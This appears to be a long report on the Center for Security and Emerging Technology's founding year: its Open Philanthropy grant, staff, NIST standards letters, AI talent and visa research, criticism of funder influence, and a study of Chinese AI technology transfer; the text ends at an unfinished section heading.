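# The Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019, Its Founding Year

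## The grant, the staff and the plan behind CSET

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank in Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, in Washington, DC. Its staff study how new technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI), affect national and international security, and they advise US officials. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, funded the launch in January 2019 with a $55 million grant. The centre's early reports covered AI talent and immigration, how China acquires foreign technology, and the supply of AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI systems.

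### Launch and founding staff

In July 2019, Wiblin and Harris (2019) published *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, an interview with CSET's first director of strategy. Toner had by then spent "the last six to nine months" setting up the centre, so work began in the later months of 2018, before the grant. Open Philanthropy made the grant in January 2019, and Georgetown announced it on 28 February. The foundation's notice that day, Muehlhauser's *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019), was one paragraph long. The grant was for $55 million over five years, or about $11 million a year, and Wiblin described it as the largest Open Philanthropy had made.

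Toner gave three reasons why CSET was established when so many proposed institutes never are. Her first was demand. Officials in Washington cover many subjects at once, and when a technical one like AI came up, they could neither learn it quickly nor tell good analysis from oversimplified cliché. Jason Matheny, the founding director, also said in Georgetown University's announcement that demand for policy analysis of AI had "grown much faster than the supply". Toner's second reason was Matheny himself, who knew both the technology and how Washington worked. Her third was Georgetown, which had a reputation in security studies, connections to decision-makers and a dean, Joel Hellman, who wanted the centre. She did not list the $55 million, though CSET could hardly have planned for thirty staff in its first year without it.

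Matheny had headed IARPA, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, from 2015 to 2018, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). IARPA funds research for the US intelligence services. He had also co-chaired the task force that wrote the White House's 2016 plan for AI research, and he sat on the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that Congress had created in 2018. Open Philanthropy wrote on its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, that it believed Matheny shared its interest in doing as much good as possible per dollar. It had checked his standing in off-the-record conversations with people in defence, intelligence and policymaking.

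His founding team mixed former intelligence officials with people from outside government:

- Dewey Murdick, director of data science, had managed programmes at IARPA, served as deputy chief scientist within the Department of Homeland Security and run science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy.
- William Hannas, lead analyst, had been the main China science and technology analyst at the Open Source Enterprise, the part of the CIA that works from published material. He had earlier taught Chinese and Korean at Georgetown.
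- Helen Toner had advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy and then spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI.
- Ben Buchanan, a faculty fellow, taught at Georgetown and had written *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a book on hacking and statecraft.

Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon cyber policy planner, joined as a senior fellow. Jamie Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, became a distinguished fellow, and Tessa Baker ran operations. Toner, one of the centre's leaders, came directly from a job in its funder's circle, a kind of link that the funder's critics would later recognise.

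### The funder's argument

Open Philanthropy expected that if AI research kept advancing quickly, calls for government action would become more frequent, and governments would respond with funding decisions or regulation. Whether those responses did good or harm would depend on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. On that view, it made more sense to fund people who understood the technology, and whom officials would already trust when the decisions came, than to campaign for a particular law.

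The foundation also had a view about what security officials were getting wrong, which it took from *Technology Roulette*, a report that Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about the report, so it was not a neutral reader. As the foundation summarised it, Danzig argued that people in national security and foreign policy focus too much on technological superiority, which is not the same as security. A country with better weapons than its rivals may still suffer accidents with them, or what Danzig calls emergent effects, which are properties of a whole system that none of its parts has on its own. His example is the First World War. Toner gave a version of it in her interview, saying that once one army began boarding trains for the front, the others had to start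 too, and mobilisation became very hard to reverse. She added that she had not checked whether historians accept this account.

Open Philanthropy thought that some of the worst risks from advanced AI were of these two kinds. Its examples of emergent effects were arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks because it expects to lose its weapons if it waits. A single-minded pursuit of superiority could make all of these risks worse. So the grant was meant to make people who took accidents and races seriously available to officials who thought mostly about staying ahead.

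The doubtful step in the plan is from good advice to good policy. Wiblin pressed Toner on whether even a clever, well-informed adviser could predict what a recommendation would do once it had passed through a government. Toner agreed that this problem rules out any grand plan with many stages. But she argued that overworked officials will make these decisions anyway, often without time to study them, and that somebody who brings a slightly different set of considerations can improve the result. She cited Robert Kennedy in the Cuban Missile Crisis, who, according to a biographer of Lyndon Johnson, thought more about civilians than the others in the room did. Her answer is reasonable, but it supports a hope of small improvements better than it supports a $55 million grant. Open Philanthropy justified a grant of that size by what it calls "hits-based" giving, which accepts that many grants will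 fail if a few succeed on a large scale.

### How the centre was to work

CSET split its researchers into two teams. An analysis team of research fellows and analysts chose questions and wrote the reports, and a data science team obtained the data for them. CSET was betting that open sources such as published papers, investment records, job postings and résumés held much useful evidence. Toner suspected that the intelligence agencies had overlooked some of it because it was open, since people used to secret material may undervalue what is publicly available.

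Most projects were to take several months and produce a long report, along with a shorter piece such as an op-ed. Staff then used the report as a reason to ask for meetings. Toner called a new publication "always a good excuse to get in touch with people". They also answered quick questions from particular offices. She expected the value to come mainly from having time to find out how things stood and to write down options specific enough for an official to adopt, down to changes in a single visa process, rather than from brilliant new ideas. CSET also aimed to train people who could move between machine learning and government. Toner cautioned that CSET was six months old and might look quite different six months later.

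CSET limited itself to AI for its first couple of years, partly because people in Washington were asking about it and partly because the founders thought the Center for Health Security at Johns Hopkins already covered biotechnology well. Within AI, officials wanted to hear about competition between the United States and China. The talent project grew out of such requests, and Toner's testimony to a congressional commission on China in June 2019 drew on the project team's drafts.

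This is a little at odds with Danzig's argument. The funder had paid for a corrective to the habit of asking who is ahead, and the centre's first large projects addressed nearly that question. Toner's own opinions went against this framing. She thought it premature to focus the discussion on AI weapons, preferred to compare AI to electricity rather than nuclear weapons, and warned that attempts to keep AI research inside the US would drive researchers abroad. But a centre that lets its audience choose the questions will also take on some of the audience's concerns, which is worth remembering when reading the early reports.

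CSET left some subjects out under the same rule. Wiblin asked whether it thought about machine learning systems that might acquire general reasoning and act in new areas as humans do. Toner replied that this was "not something that I consider in my day job", though it was interesting to read about at weekends. She said people in Washington viewed the idea with healthy scepticism, and CSET concentrated on near-term decisions. CSET has since taken up related subjects. In its annual report for 2025, it described a closed workshop on the automation of AI research and several papers on China's pursuit of artificial general intelligence, and promised more work on the frontier of AI.

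### Advice on standards, and a cybersecurity programme

CSET sent its early work on AI accidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. NIST had asked the public how the government should support standards for AI. In a letter of 31 May 2019, CSET defined a trustworthy AI system as one that "consistently works as intended across its prescribed domain of use". Such a system might fail because somebody attacks it, its designers specified the wrong goal, or the world differs from the data it was trained on. Nobody yet had common measures for any of this, so developers could spend too little or too much on caution, and rival states would struggle to agree on how to develop and use the technology.

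The letter laid out the steps NIST should take towards standards: list the ways people use AI, assess how a system could fail in each and how bad the harm would be, rank the risks, and only then build metrics and benchmarks. For the research this would need, CSET proposed a National AI Testbed, a digital platform holding public and non-public datasets, code and testing environments, where universities, companies and agencies could try out their models. The testbed might also give vetted researchers access to models too risky to publish, without releasing the code to everyone. OpenAI had recently held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. CSET found a precedent for the testbed in the 2016 White House research plan, which came from the task force that Matheny had co-chaired.

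After NIST published a draft plan, CSET wrote again on 19 July. It repeated the test bed proposal and argued that commercial pressure to ship products quickly might lead industry to neglect safety standards. As evidence it cited MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measured training performance and had little to do with safety. It also recommended standards that specify the required result but not the method, since these are less likely to stifle a young technology. Of CSET's early writings, the two letters are the closest to the concerns behind the grant. They are also the least data-driven, relying on argument and other people's technical papers.

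A second funder, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, broadened CSET's research with a two-year grant for a programme named CyberAI, which was close to the work of Buchanan and Sulmeyer. The grant page, Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, lists four subjects: an introduction to where AI and cybersecurity meet, AI in offensive operations, AI in defensive operations, and the risk of accidents in cyber operations. The last subject extended Danzig's worry to a field where software already acts quickly against an adversary. Hewlett later gave smaller sums to support the centre as a whole, $300,000 in December 2023 and $275,000 in October 2024. CyberAI was still one of CSET's research teams in 2025.

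### What became of the funder's doubts

Open Philanthropy had published its reservations alongside its case for the grant. It feared the grant might be premature, since the benefits and risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood and useful advice might not yet be possible. Two and a half years later, CSET announced new funding in 2021 and counted more than 120 reports, over 50 full-time staff, and citations by the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on AI. Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one was validation. The citations show that officials were reading the work, but they are weaker evidence that the advice was right, and Matheny was himself a member of one of the bodies that had cited it.

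Another fear was that CSET might bring on regulation too early by drawing attention to AI and security. The centre's own advice in 2019 leaned against early regulation. Toner warned about restricting research, and in the NIST letters the centre insisted that research come before standards. Nothing in this record ties CSET to an early and harmful rule. The concern returned in 2023 as a complaint about Open Philanthropy's wider network and about Matheny in a later job.

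The third reservation concerned Matheny personally. If he left, the foundation wrote, "we would need to reconsider our support". He left in March 2021, for senior technology posts at the White House, and has led the RAND Corporation, a much older research organisation, since July 2022, as *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) records. RAND (2026) still named him as its president in April 2026. Open Philanthropy had added $8 million in January 2021, while he was in charge. That August, five months after he had gone, it gave $38.92 million more over three years. Whatever reconsidering took place, the foundation kept paying. (CSET put the second increase at $42 million. On either figure the total since 2019 passed $100 million.)

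Murdick took over as interim director and stayed on as director. By 2023 the centre had 63 full-time staff. Toner succeeded him as interim executive director on 2 September 2025. By mid-2026 CSET's *Our Team* listed her as executive director, and Hannas was still lead analyst, as he had been from the start.

### Criticism of Open Philanthropy's influence

In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon described Open Philanthropy's reach in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The foundation gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, including CSET. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Bordelon wrote it had "effectively created". That spring it had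 also given RAND more than $15 million to spend at Matheny's discretion. According to the article, CSET got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy.

The critics Bordelon cited made two charges. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that the network steered Congress towards speculative catastrophes and away from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. The second charge concerned conflicts of interest. Moskovitz had invested in the AI company Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given $30 million to OpenAI. Luke Muehlhauser, who investigated all three CSET grants for the foundation, sat on Anthropic's board, and Matheny had just joined the trust that helps to govern the company. Raji argued that licences for advanced AI, which Matheny had recommended to Congress while at RAND,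 would entrench the leading firms. Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, called placing fellows in Congress a conflict of interest.

The people and organisations named gave these replies:

- Mike Levine, for Open Philanthropy, said that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe and that it was "misguided" to suspect financial motives. Muehlhauser, he said, had no financial interest in Anthropic, and rules for the most powerful models would weigh most on the richest companies.
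- Moskovitz said that any returns from his Anthropic investment would go back into philanthropy.
- Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said that the fellowship pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks.
- Jeffrey Hiday, for RAND, said that its rules stopped funders from influencing its analysis, and he called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee".
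- Alexa Whaley, for the Center for a New American Security, said that it took no institutional positions and accepted money from many sources.
- Tessa Baker, for CSET, said that it kept "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasised present harms.

Fortune (2023) summarised the article as showing influence exercised "covertly". The word fits CSET poorly, because the foundation announced the grant on the same day as Georgetown and published its reasons and its doubts. The charge about attention also fits the CSET of 2019 poorly, because its director of strategy was then telling interviewers that general-purpose reasoning machines were outside its work. That charge has more force for 2023, when Murdick testified to the Senate on long-term risks. Dependence on one donor is a fair concern for the whole period, and a spokesperson's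 assurance cannot settle it, but readers can check the evidence in each report.

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reported that Matheny, after joining the White House, had brought Buchanan over from CSET under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets outside institutions lend staff to the government. Some people quoted in the article saw a conflict of interest because both men had ties to a non-profit whose funder was a major investor in Anthropic.

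CSET's money now comes from more sources. Google.org and Craig Falls top its 2025 donor list, having each given $1 million or more, followed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the Hewlett Foundation. The chip designer NVIDIA gave a small sum. Open Philanthropy is not listed under either of its names, possibly only because it had paid out its grants earlier. Richard Danzig is among the donors who gave less than $15,000.

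## AI talent and immigration, studied through career and visa records

CSET's talent project, which grew out of requests from officials, produced three reports between September and December 2019. They covered AI talent, meaning people trained to build or study AI systems, and focused on foreigners who take degrees in the field at US universities. Their most important measure is the stay rate, the share of these international graduates who are still in the United States a given time after their degree. Graduates who want to stay have to obtain several visas in turn.

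### From student visa to green card

Arnold, Heston and colleagues (2019), in *Immigration Policy and the U.S. AI Sector*, described the usual route as it stood that year:

1. The student enters on an F-1 visa. These have no annual limit, and in 2019 a holder could stay until the studies ended, including any further degree.
2. After graduating, the student can work under Optional Practical Training (OPT), an extension of the student visa. It lasts one year, or three in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and also has no annual limit.
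3. An employer applies for an H-1B visa, which is for skilled jobs, lasts three years and is renewable once. The law allows 85,000 new ones a year, with 20,000 of them reserved for people who hold a master's degree or doctorate from a US university. Applications always exceed the cap, so the government holds a lottery. Universities and some non-profits are exempt from the cap.
4. The employer sponsors the worker for a green card, which gives permanent residence and, usually after five years, the right to apply for citizenship. About 140,000 employment-based cards are available a year, spouses and children included. No country's nationals may receive more than 7 per cent of the employment and family cards combined.

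OPT is valuable largely because it gives graduates more attempts at the H-1B lottery. One big technology employer reported that only 50 to 60 per cent of its entries were successful. At the lower rate, and assuming each year's draw is independent, a graduate's chance of being selected rises from 50 per cent with one attempt to 87.5 per cent (1 − 0.5³) with the three attempts that three years of OPT allow. In late 2018 Intel was using OPT to keep more than a thousand employees who had lost that year's lottery.

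The country limit on green cards affects Indians most. A European could apply at once and a Chinese national after several years, but an Indian with a Stanford doctorate in machine learning and a job at Microsoft could expect to wait decades. A worker who changed jobs during that wait might lose both the H-1B and their place in the queue.

### Counting the AI workforce

*Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (2019), Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold's compilation of others' published statistics, showed that nobody in 2019 knew how many AI workers there were. Element AI, a Canadian company, had counted about 22,000 people worldwide with doctorates who could do AI research. The research institute of Tencent, a Chinese technology company, put the number of AI researchers and practitioners at 300,000. Diffbot, an AI firm, found more than 700,000 people skilled in machine learning.

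The largest count is about 32 times the smallest, mostly because the three organisations were counting different people. Element AI tried to count people who could advance the field, while the other two seem to have included people with basic machine learning or even just software skills. Their sources were also incomplete, since Element AI relied on LinkedIn, which few people in China use, and Diffbot covered China poorly. A count based on authorship of conference papers would have missed company staff, who have less reason to publish. Estimates still vary. EIG, a US economic policy think tank, lists recent ones for the United States alone that range from 90,000 people with AI job titles to 285,235 AI jobs.

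Zwetsloot and his co-authors occasionally used graduate students in computer science and computer engineering as a proxy for AI talent. Surveys indicated that people with graduate degrees in these fields still held most of the important jobs on AI teams, and the records on them were better than those on anyone else. In 2017, non-residents made up 62 per cent of PhD students in these fields and about 70 per cent of master's students. Around three quarters of the PhD students on temporary visas stayed in the United States for at least ten years. The rate was about 85 per cent for Indian and Chinese students and 60 to 70 per cent for citizens of allied countries.

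The proxy is reasonable for graduate study but weaker for the workforce, because it leaves out AI workers who trained in mathematics, statistics or physics and includes computer scientists who never work on AI. The report's counts of foreign-born workers also include many people who don't depend on a visa. About half of the foreign-born staff in university computer science and engineering departments, for example, had become citizens.

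### The proposed rule changes

For the second report, Arnold and colleagues combined agency data with background conversations with people in AI and immigration. They found that companies with active AI programmes had hired more than 34,000 H-1B workers from 2015 to 2018. That figure covers all H-1B hires at these companies, so it would include accountants as well as machine learning engineers. They provisionally estimated that several thousand people with significant AI skills entered each year through the H-1B and ten to fifteen thousand through OPT.

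They then went through the immigration rules and proposed changes, some for Congress and some for the agencies:

- Congress should exempt graduates of top US AI programmes, and AI researchers and entrepreneurs, from the caps on H-1Bs and green cards, or create new visas for them. It could also raise the caps for everyone, or at least tie them to population or economic growth.
- Congress should abolish the 7 per cent country limit.
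- The administration should drop its plans to restrict OPT and defend the programme in court. If necessary, Congress should write it into law.
- Students should keep their status for as long as they study, without a fixed number of years.
- The immigration agency should put into effect the International Entrepreneur Rule of 2016, which would let many foreign founders stay and work.
- It should withdraw guidance from October 2017 that told officials not to defer to earlier approvals when somebody renewed a visa.
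- Spouses of H-1B workers waiting for green cards should keep their work permits, and spouses of PhD students should get them.
- AI workers should be able to apply for a green card without a sponsor. The authors conceded that this would help only a little while the caps remained.

They opposed the popular alternative of moving visas from relatives to skilled workers without raising the total. They pointed out that skilled workers have families too, and that 47 per cent of the people who got family or diversity-lottery green cards in 2015 were college-educated, compared with 29 per cent of native-born Americans. They also thought immigration screening was too blunt a tool for stopping foreign students from transferring technology, though they admitted that outsiders could not judge the confidential measures.

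This is the kind of detail Toner had hoped for, down to individual visa procedures. But there was little evidence for choosing among the proposals. In the companion report of the same month, Zwetsloot and colleagues wrote that without more data on AI workers' backgrounds and immigration status "it will remain unclear" which reforms would help most. Arnold and his co-authors, who fairly called their paper preliminary, had requested such data under the Freedom of Information Act and were still waiting for it.

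### The careers of 2,000 PhD graduates

In December 2019 CSET published *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, by Zwetsloot and co-authors. This time the centre had collected its own data, the kind of work it had set up a data science team to do. The paper used career histories for 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of US universities, 43,000 immigration records of AI professionals, and several surveys.

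Zwetsloot explained the need for career data in an article for Good Authority, a politics site. People who feared an exodus usually cited China's education ministry, which reported that eight students returned in 2018 for every ten who went abroad, up from one in ten in the early 2000s. But that figure combined Chinese students in every country, subject and degree level. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wrongly claimed in 2018 that "nearly all" Chinese STEM graduate students went home. US surveys of new PhDs were much better, but they recorded where people planned to go rather than where they went, which career histories show.

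About 90 per cent of the international graduates took a job in the United States straight after the degree, and the rate was about the same for the classes of 2014 and 2018. More than 80 per cent stayed at least five years. Stay rates were above 90 per cent for graduates from Taiwan, India, Iran and China, and around 75 per cent for Europeans. Most of those who left went to allies and partners such as Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea, and fewer than 20 per cent went to China. Leaving was not always final. In a later CSET survey, *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, AI PhDs working abroad said they were likely to move to another country.

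US universities produced about 3,000 international PhDs a year in AI-related fields. If 90 per cent of them took US jobs, about 300 a year would have left the country right after graduating. If under 20 per cent of those went to China, that would be fewer than 60 people a year.

The five-year figure is less reliable than the figure for first jobs. It covers only the earliest graduates in the data, those who had finished by about 2014 and so had been out for five years when the report appeared. Roughly half of that time came before the immigration changes that began in 2017.

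Among graduates who went into the private sector, more than 40 per cent of the domestic ones worked at small companies, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of the international ones. The researchers attributed the gap to the visa system, since a start-up can seldom afford the legal costs or wait a year for a lottery. A study from Cornell and the University of California, San Diego, which Arnold and colleagues had cited, supports this explanation. Foreign PhDs who needed a visa were as likely as Americans to apply for start-up jobs and to get offers, but 56 per cent less likely to work at a start-up, which makes visas the most likely cause. A general drift to big employers may also contribute. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, found that as pay in industry rose, AI researchers increasingly moved to large, established firms.

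The biggest gap in the evidence is what master's students did after graduating. About 44,000 international students a year took master's degrees in AI-related fields, and no government survey or other source tracked them afterwards. They made up 79 per cent of international AI graduates, while PhDs made up 5 per cent. If their stay rate differed from that of PhDs by ten percentage points, the difference would be 4,400 people a year, more than the number of international students who completed AI PhDs each year. Zwetsloot said there was no way to know, and the report recommended that the government collect the data. The report's headline findings on retention cover only PhDs.

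### From high stay rates to a warning

The paper warned that the United States "stands to lose a vital asset" unless it changed its immigration policy. It had found no fall in stay rates, so it based the warning on growing obstacles in the United States and growing competition from other countries.

The obstacles are awkward evidence for that claim, because according to the paper they had been growing for two decades while stay rates held steady. This might mean that graduates will put up with a great deal. But stay rates measured over five years cannot show the effect of a green card queue that lasts much longer, and one study estimated the wait for a newly sponsored Indian AI PhD at around 50 years. Abolishing OPT would also be a different sort of obstacle, because graduates without another visa would have to leave even if they wanted to stay. In 2019, opponents were challenging the programme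 in court and the administration wanted to cut it back, as Axios reported in *A threat to American AI talent* (2019). Earlier research had also found that immigration policy has a large effect on stay rates, according to *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

On competition, the report noted that the US share of funding deals for AI start-ups had dropped from over 70 per cent in 2013 to 40 per cent in 2018, and that nearly two dozen countries had opened start-up visas. It also noted that the number of US universities where foreign applicants turned down places in order to study in their home country or a third country had tripled between 2016 and 2018. The report warned that graduates might leave and that students might stop coming, but the career data covered only the first risk, because a stay rate does not count students who never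 arrived. Zwetsloot acknowledged in Good Authority that past trends are "an uncertain guide to the future".

### Was there a shortage?

CSET's case for easier visas also assumed that the country was short of AI workers. As evidence, Zwetsloot and colleagues noted that demand for "deep learning" skills on Monster.com had grown more than thirtyfold from 2015 to 2017, and that AI postings on Indeed had more than doubled in three years while searches for such jobs grew slowly. In a note, they acknowledged that experts dispute whether STEM fields in general have a shortage, citing Michael Teitelbaum's *Falling Behind?* (2014), but said they knew of no expert who doubted the shortage in AI.

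Much of this evidence came from employers and recruiters, who benefit from a larger supply of applicants. Thirtyfold growth from a tiny base shows that demand was rising fast, but not whether higher pay would soon have drawn in enough people. The claim that foreigners were not displacing Americans in AI rested on interviews in which executives said they would hire both.

Critics say the H-1B has become an outsourcing mechanism, pointing to large companies that replaced whole IT departments with visa holders and to the low-paying staffing firms that were long its heaviest users. Arnold and colleagues replied that companies with AI programmes pay their H-1B staff more than other employers do and sponsor more of them for green cards. That distinguishes the AI companies from the staffing firms, but answering the critics would require comparing H-1B pay with what Americans earn in the same jobs.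 The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has made a similar complaint about OPT. In *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026), a spokesperson called it "a pipeline for cheap foreign labor", and the department said it had found schools, employers and students running "pay-to-stay" schemes.

Another objection is that foreign students crowd out domestic ones. Critics could cite CSET's finding that the number of domestic graduate students in AI-related programmes had not risen since 1990. The September report gives a different explanation, a shortage of teachers. Applications to Berkeley's doctoral programme in electrical engineering and computer science rose from 341 in 2008 to more than 2,500 in 2017, while the entering class grew from 10 to 38. If a shortage of places limits training, the critics are right that the country could train more Americans, but keeping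 foreigners out would not by itself provide more professors.

Newer evidence leans towards CSET's view but doesn't settle the question. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, concluded that demand seemed to be growing faster than supply, "to the limited extent we can assess it". Akcigit and colleagues found that the top 1 per cent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001. This suggests that top scientists are scarce, but provides very little evidence about whether new master's graduates are.

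### Retention and arrivals since 2019

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) comes closest to testing the warning directly. It followed up a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degrees in China and were working at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. These researchers were already successful, and many were probably past the hardest visa steps, but the result closely matches the 2019 stay rates and covers a period that included indictments, visa delays and a pandemic.

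One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and later founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. The small number of people leaving, fewer than 60 a year, is less reassuring if one of them is someone like Yang.

For STEM as a whole, the claim in *Keeping Top AI Talent* that stay rates were likely to remain high beyond five years now looks too strong. Shvadron and colleagues linked STEM dissertations from 1980 to 2019 with their authors' later publications, using the address on each paper as the author's location. About 10 per cent of all graduates, Americans included, had left the United States after five years and 25 per cent after fifteen, and these rates had been stable for decades. In AI, 20 to 30 per cent left within fifteen years. The fifteen-year rate for STEM was about half the foreign share of graduates, so if every leaver were foreign, about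 half of the foreign graduates would remain. The true proportion is higher because some leavers are Americans, and the method covers only people who go on publishing. Shvadron and colleagues also found that US patents still account for half of all patent citations to the work emigrants do after leaving, down from 70 per cent for their earlier work.

The sharpest change is in arrivals. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly inflow of AI researchers and developers has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year alone. These figures imply that it had fallen by about 45 per cent before the final year. The accompanying chart plots net flows, so a rise in departures may explain part of the decline. Fortune (2026) noted that more researchers still enter the United States than leave it. Sheehan and Zhuang found a milder trend at NeurIPS, where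 the share of top authors working at US institutions fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022, while China's rose from 11 to 28 per cent. CSET's 2019 warning has so far been more accurate about attracting people from abroad than about retaining graduates.

### The visa changes of 2026

Almost all of the retention evidence predates the latest policy changes, which go against several of CSET's proposals. In July 2026, DHS stopped letting foreign students stay for as long as they studied and gave them fixed terms instead (Law360, *DHS Finalizes Fixed Admission Terms For Foreign Students*). A federal judge struck down President Trump's $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*), and an appeals court declined to revive it (Deccan Chronicle, *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026). The administration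 renewed the fee in September, along with other restrictions (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026).

DHS has also proposed two fees by regulation. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes charging $103,265 for every H-1B petition under the cap, including those for people with advanced US degrees. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposes charging $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. DHS expects universities to pay the OPT fee, and some people warned that it would deter foreigners from studying in the US at all, as Alonso (2026) reported in *Trump Proposes $70K Fee for Foreign Student Work Program*. Because OPT rests on regulations, DHS can try to make it unaffordable without asking Congress. CSET had this weakness in mind in 2019 when it proposed writing the programme into law.

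If both proposals took effect as drafted, one period of OPT followed by a capped H-1B would cost a university and an employer a combined $173,265. The H-1B portion would not apply to a PhD graduate who joined a university, since universities are exempt from the cap. It would apply to most of the 44,000 master's graduates a year, whose careers nobody was tracking, since they presumably go to companies.

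## Technology transfer, studied through Chinese-language documents

In September 2019, CSET published *China's Access to Foreign AI Technology* (Hannas and Chang, 2019), a study of how Chinese organisations obtained AI knowledge from abroad. It counted students among the ways technology left the United States, while CSET's talent reports, the first two of which came out the same month, treated Chinese students as people the country should try to keep. The study's subject was technology transfer, the movement of technical knowledge, products or skilled people from one country to another by legal or illegal means. American discussion of technology transfer was mostly about theft, and Hannas and Chang thought that emphasis was wrong.

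### What they read and how they sorted it

Hannas had co-written a 2013 book, *Chinese Industrial Espionage*, on how China acquired foreign technology in general. For CSET, he and Chang listed the routes again and searched recent online postings for signs that each was now being used to acquire AI technology. They read government plans, ministry notices, recruitment sites, and the websites of companies, laboratories, and professional associations of ethnic Chinese scientists and engineers living abroad. They found that the Chinese versions of the American associations' websites usually included a pledge to support China's development.

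They sorted the routes into three classes:

- **Legal** transfers break no law in the country the technology comes from. Examples are buying technology, investing in companies, joint research, conferences and enrolment at US universities.
- **Illegal** transfers include espionage, hacking, patent infringement, reverse engineering and breach of contract.
- **Extralegal** transfers go through organisations that outsiders seldom scrutinise, so nobody outside can know whether a given transaction is legal. Examples are talent recruitment programmes, technology transfer centres, professional associations and business parks for returning scholars.

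"Extralegal" means that outsiders don't know whether a transfer was legal, not that it was illegal. An engineer who goes home with her own invention and one who goes home with her employer's source code could rent offices in the same business park, and both transfers would count as extralegal. The illegal category also includes breach of contract, which is not normally a crime, and reverse engineering, which US trade-secret law allows if the product was obtained lawfully.

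### From a national plan to a start-up park

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national AI plan in July 2017 that called for recruiting top AI experts worldwide, with "special channels and policies" for the best of them. This recruitment was to be coordinated with existing schemes such as the Thousand Talents Plan, which had recruited scientists from abroad since 2008. The plan also recommended the "flexible introduction" of talent, a stock term that, according to Hannas and Chang, covers informal acquisition as well as formal hiring.

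Ministries then wrote their own plans. In December 2017 the industry ministry promised to attract AI talent "by various means", another stock phrase for informal access. In April 2018 the education ministry told universities to set up joint laboratories with foreign partners and bring in well-known scholars. The human resources ministry publishes a notice each year on support for start-ups founded by returning scholars, listing up to ten fields it wants. AI was eighth on the 2018 list and second on the 2019 list, behind advanced equipment manufacturing.

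Officials spread such calls through government websites, technology brokers and Chinese consulates. Applicants typically need at least a master's degree from abroad and their own intellectual property rights in a marketable technology, though Hannas and Chang did not know how strictly the rule on rights was enforced. Successful applicants get subsidised space in a park for returning scholars. Hannas and Chang found start-ups working on AI, machine learning or intelligent manufacturing in such parks in 22 places, including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen.

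So they could follow a priority from the cabinet down to the parks, but not a particular technology from an American laboratory to a Chinese start-up. They conceded that open sources do not normally show which office, if any, asked for a given item. AI's rise from eighth place to second may also reflect only a growing interest in AI that China shared with many other countries.

### The limits of the evidence

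Because the Thousand Talents Plan had recently stopped posting lists of its recruits, Hannas and Chang searched for the programme's name together with AI disciplines, and stopped at 100 examples. The recruits they found were overwhelmingly from the United States and typically university professors. Some held appointments in both China and the United States, and some had received support from both the Chinese government and the US Department of Defense.

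The search stopped at 100, so it can't give a total, and its results are not a random sample. Most recruits came from the United States, which is unsurprising because it had the most experts to recruit. According to one estimate in USCC (2019), the transcript of a June 2019 hearing, 41 per cent of the world's AI experts were there.

Other figures came from organisations with a reason to exaggerate. One association in California claimed 21,000 members and said it had supported 5,000 start-ups. A Chinese talent exchange body listed about 6,570 transfers of foreign knowledge on its website, including an AI-based camera that researchers had worked on at the University of Alabama. Hannas and Chang marked the membership figure as a claim but could not check it.

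The authors described their examples as representative and did not try to be exhaustive. Without a count of all the transfers, though, readers can't tell how representative the examples are. The authors also didn't measure how much any route contributed to Chinese AI. They said they knew of no metric for comparing what each country gained from American companies' laboratories in China, such as the one Microsoft had run in Beijing since 1998. The paper shows that many routes existed and that Chinese officials wanted to use them for AI, but not whether closing any one of them would have made a difference.

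### Is most AI transfer legal?

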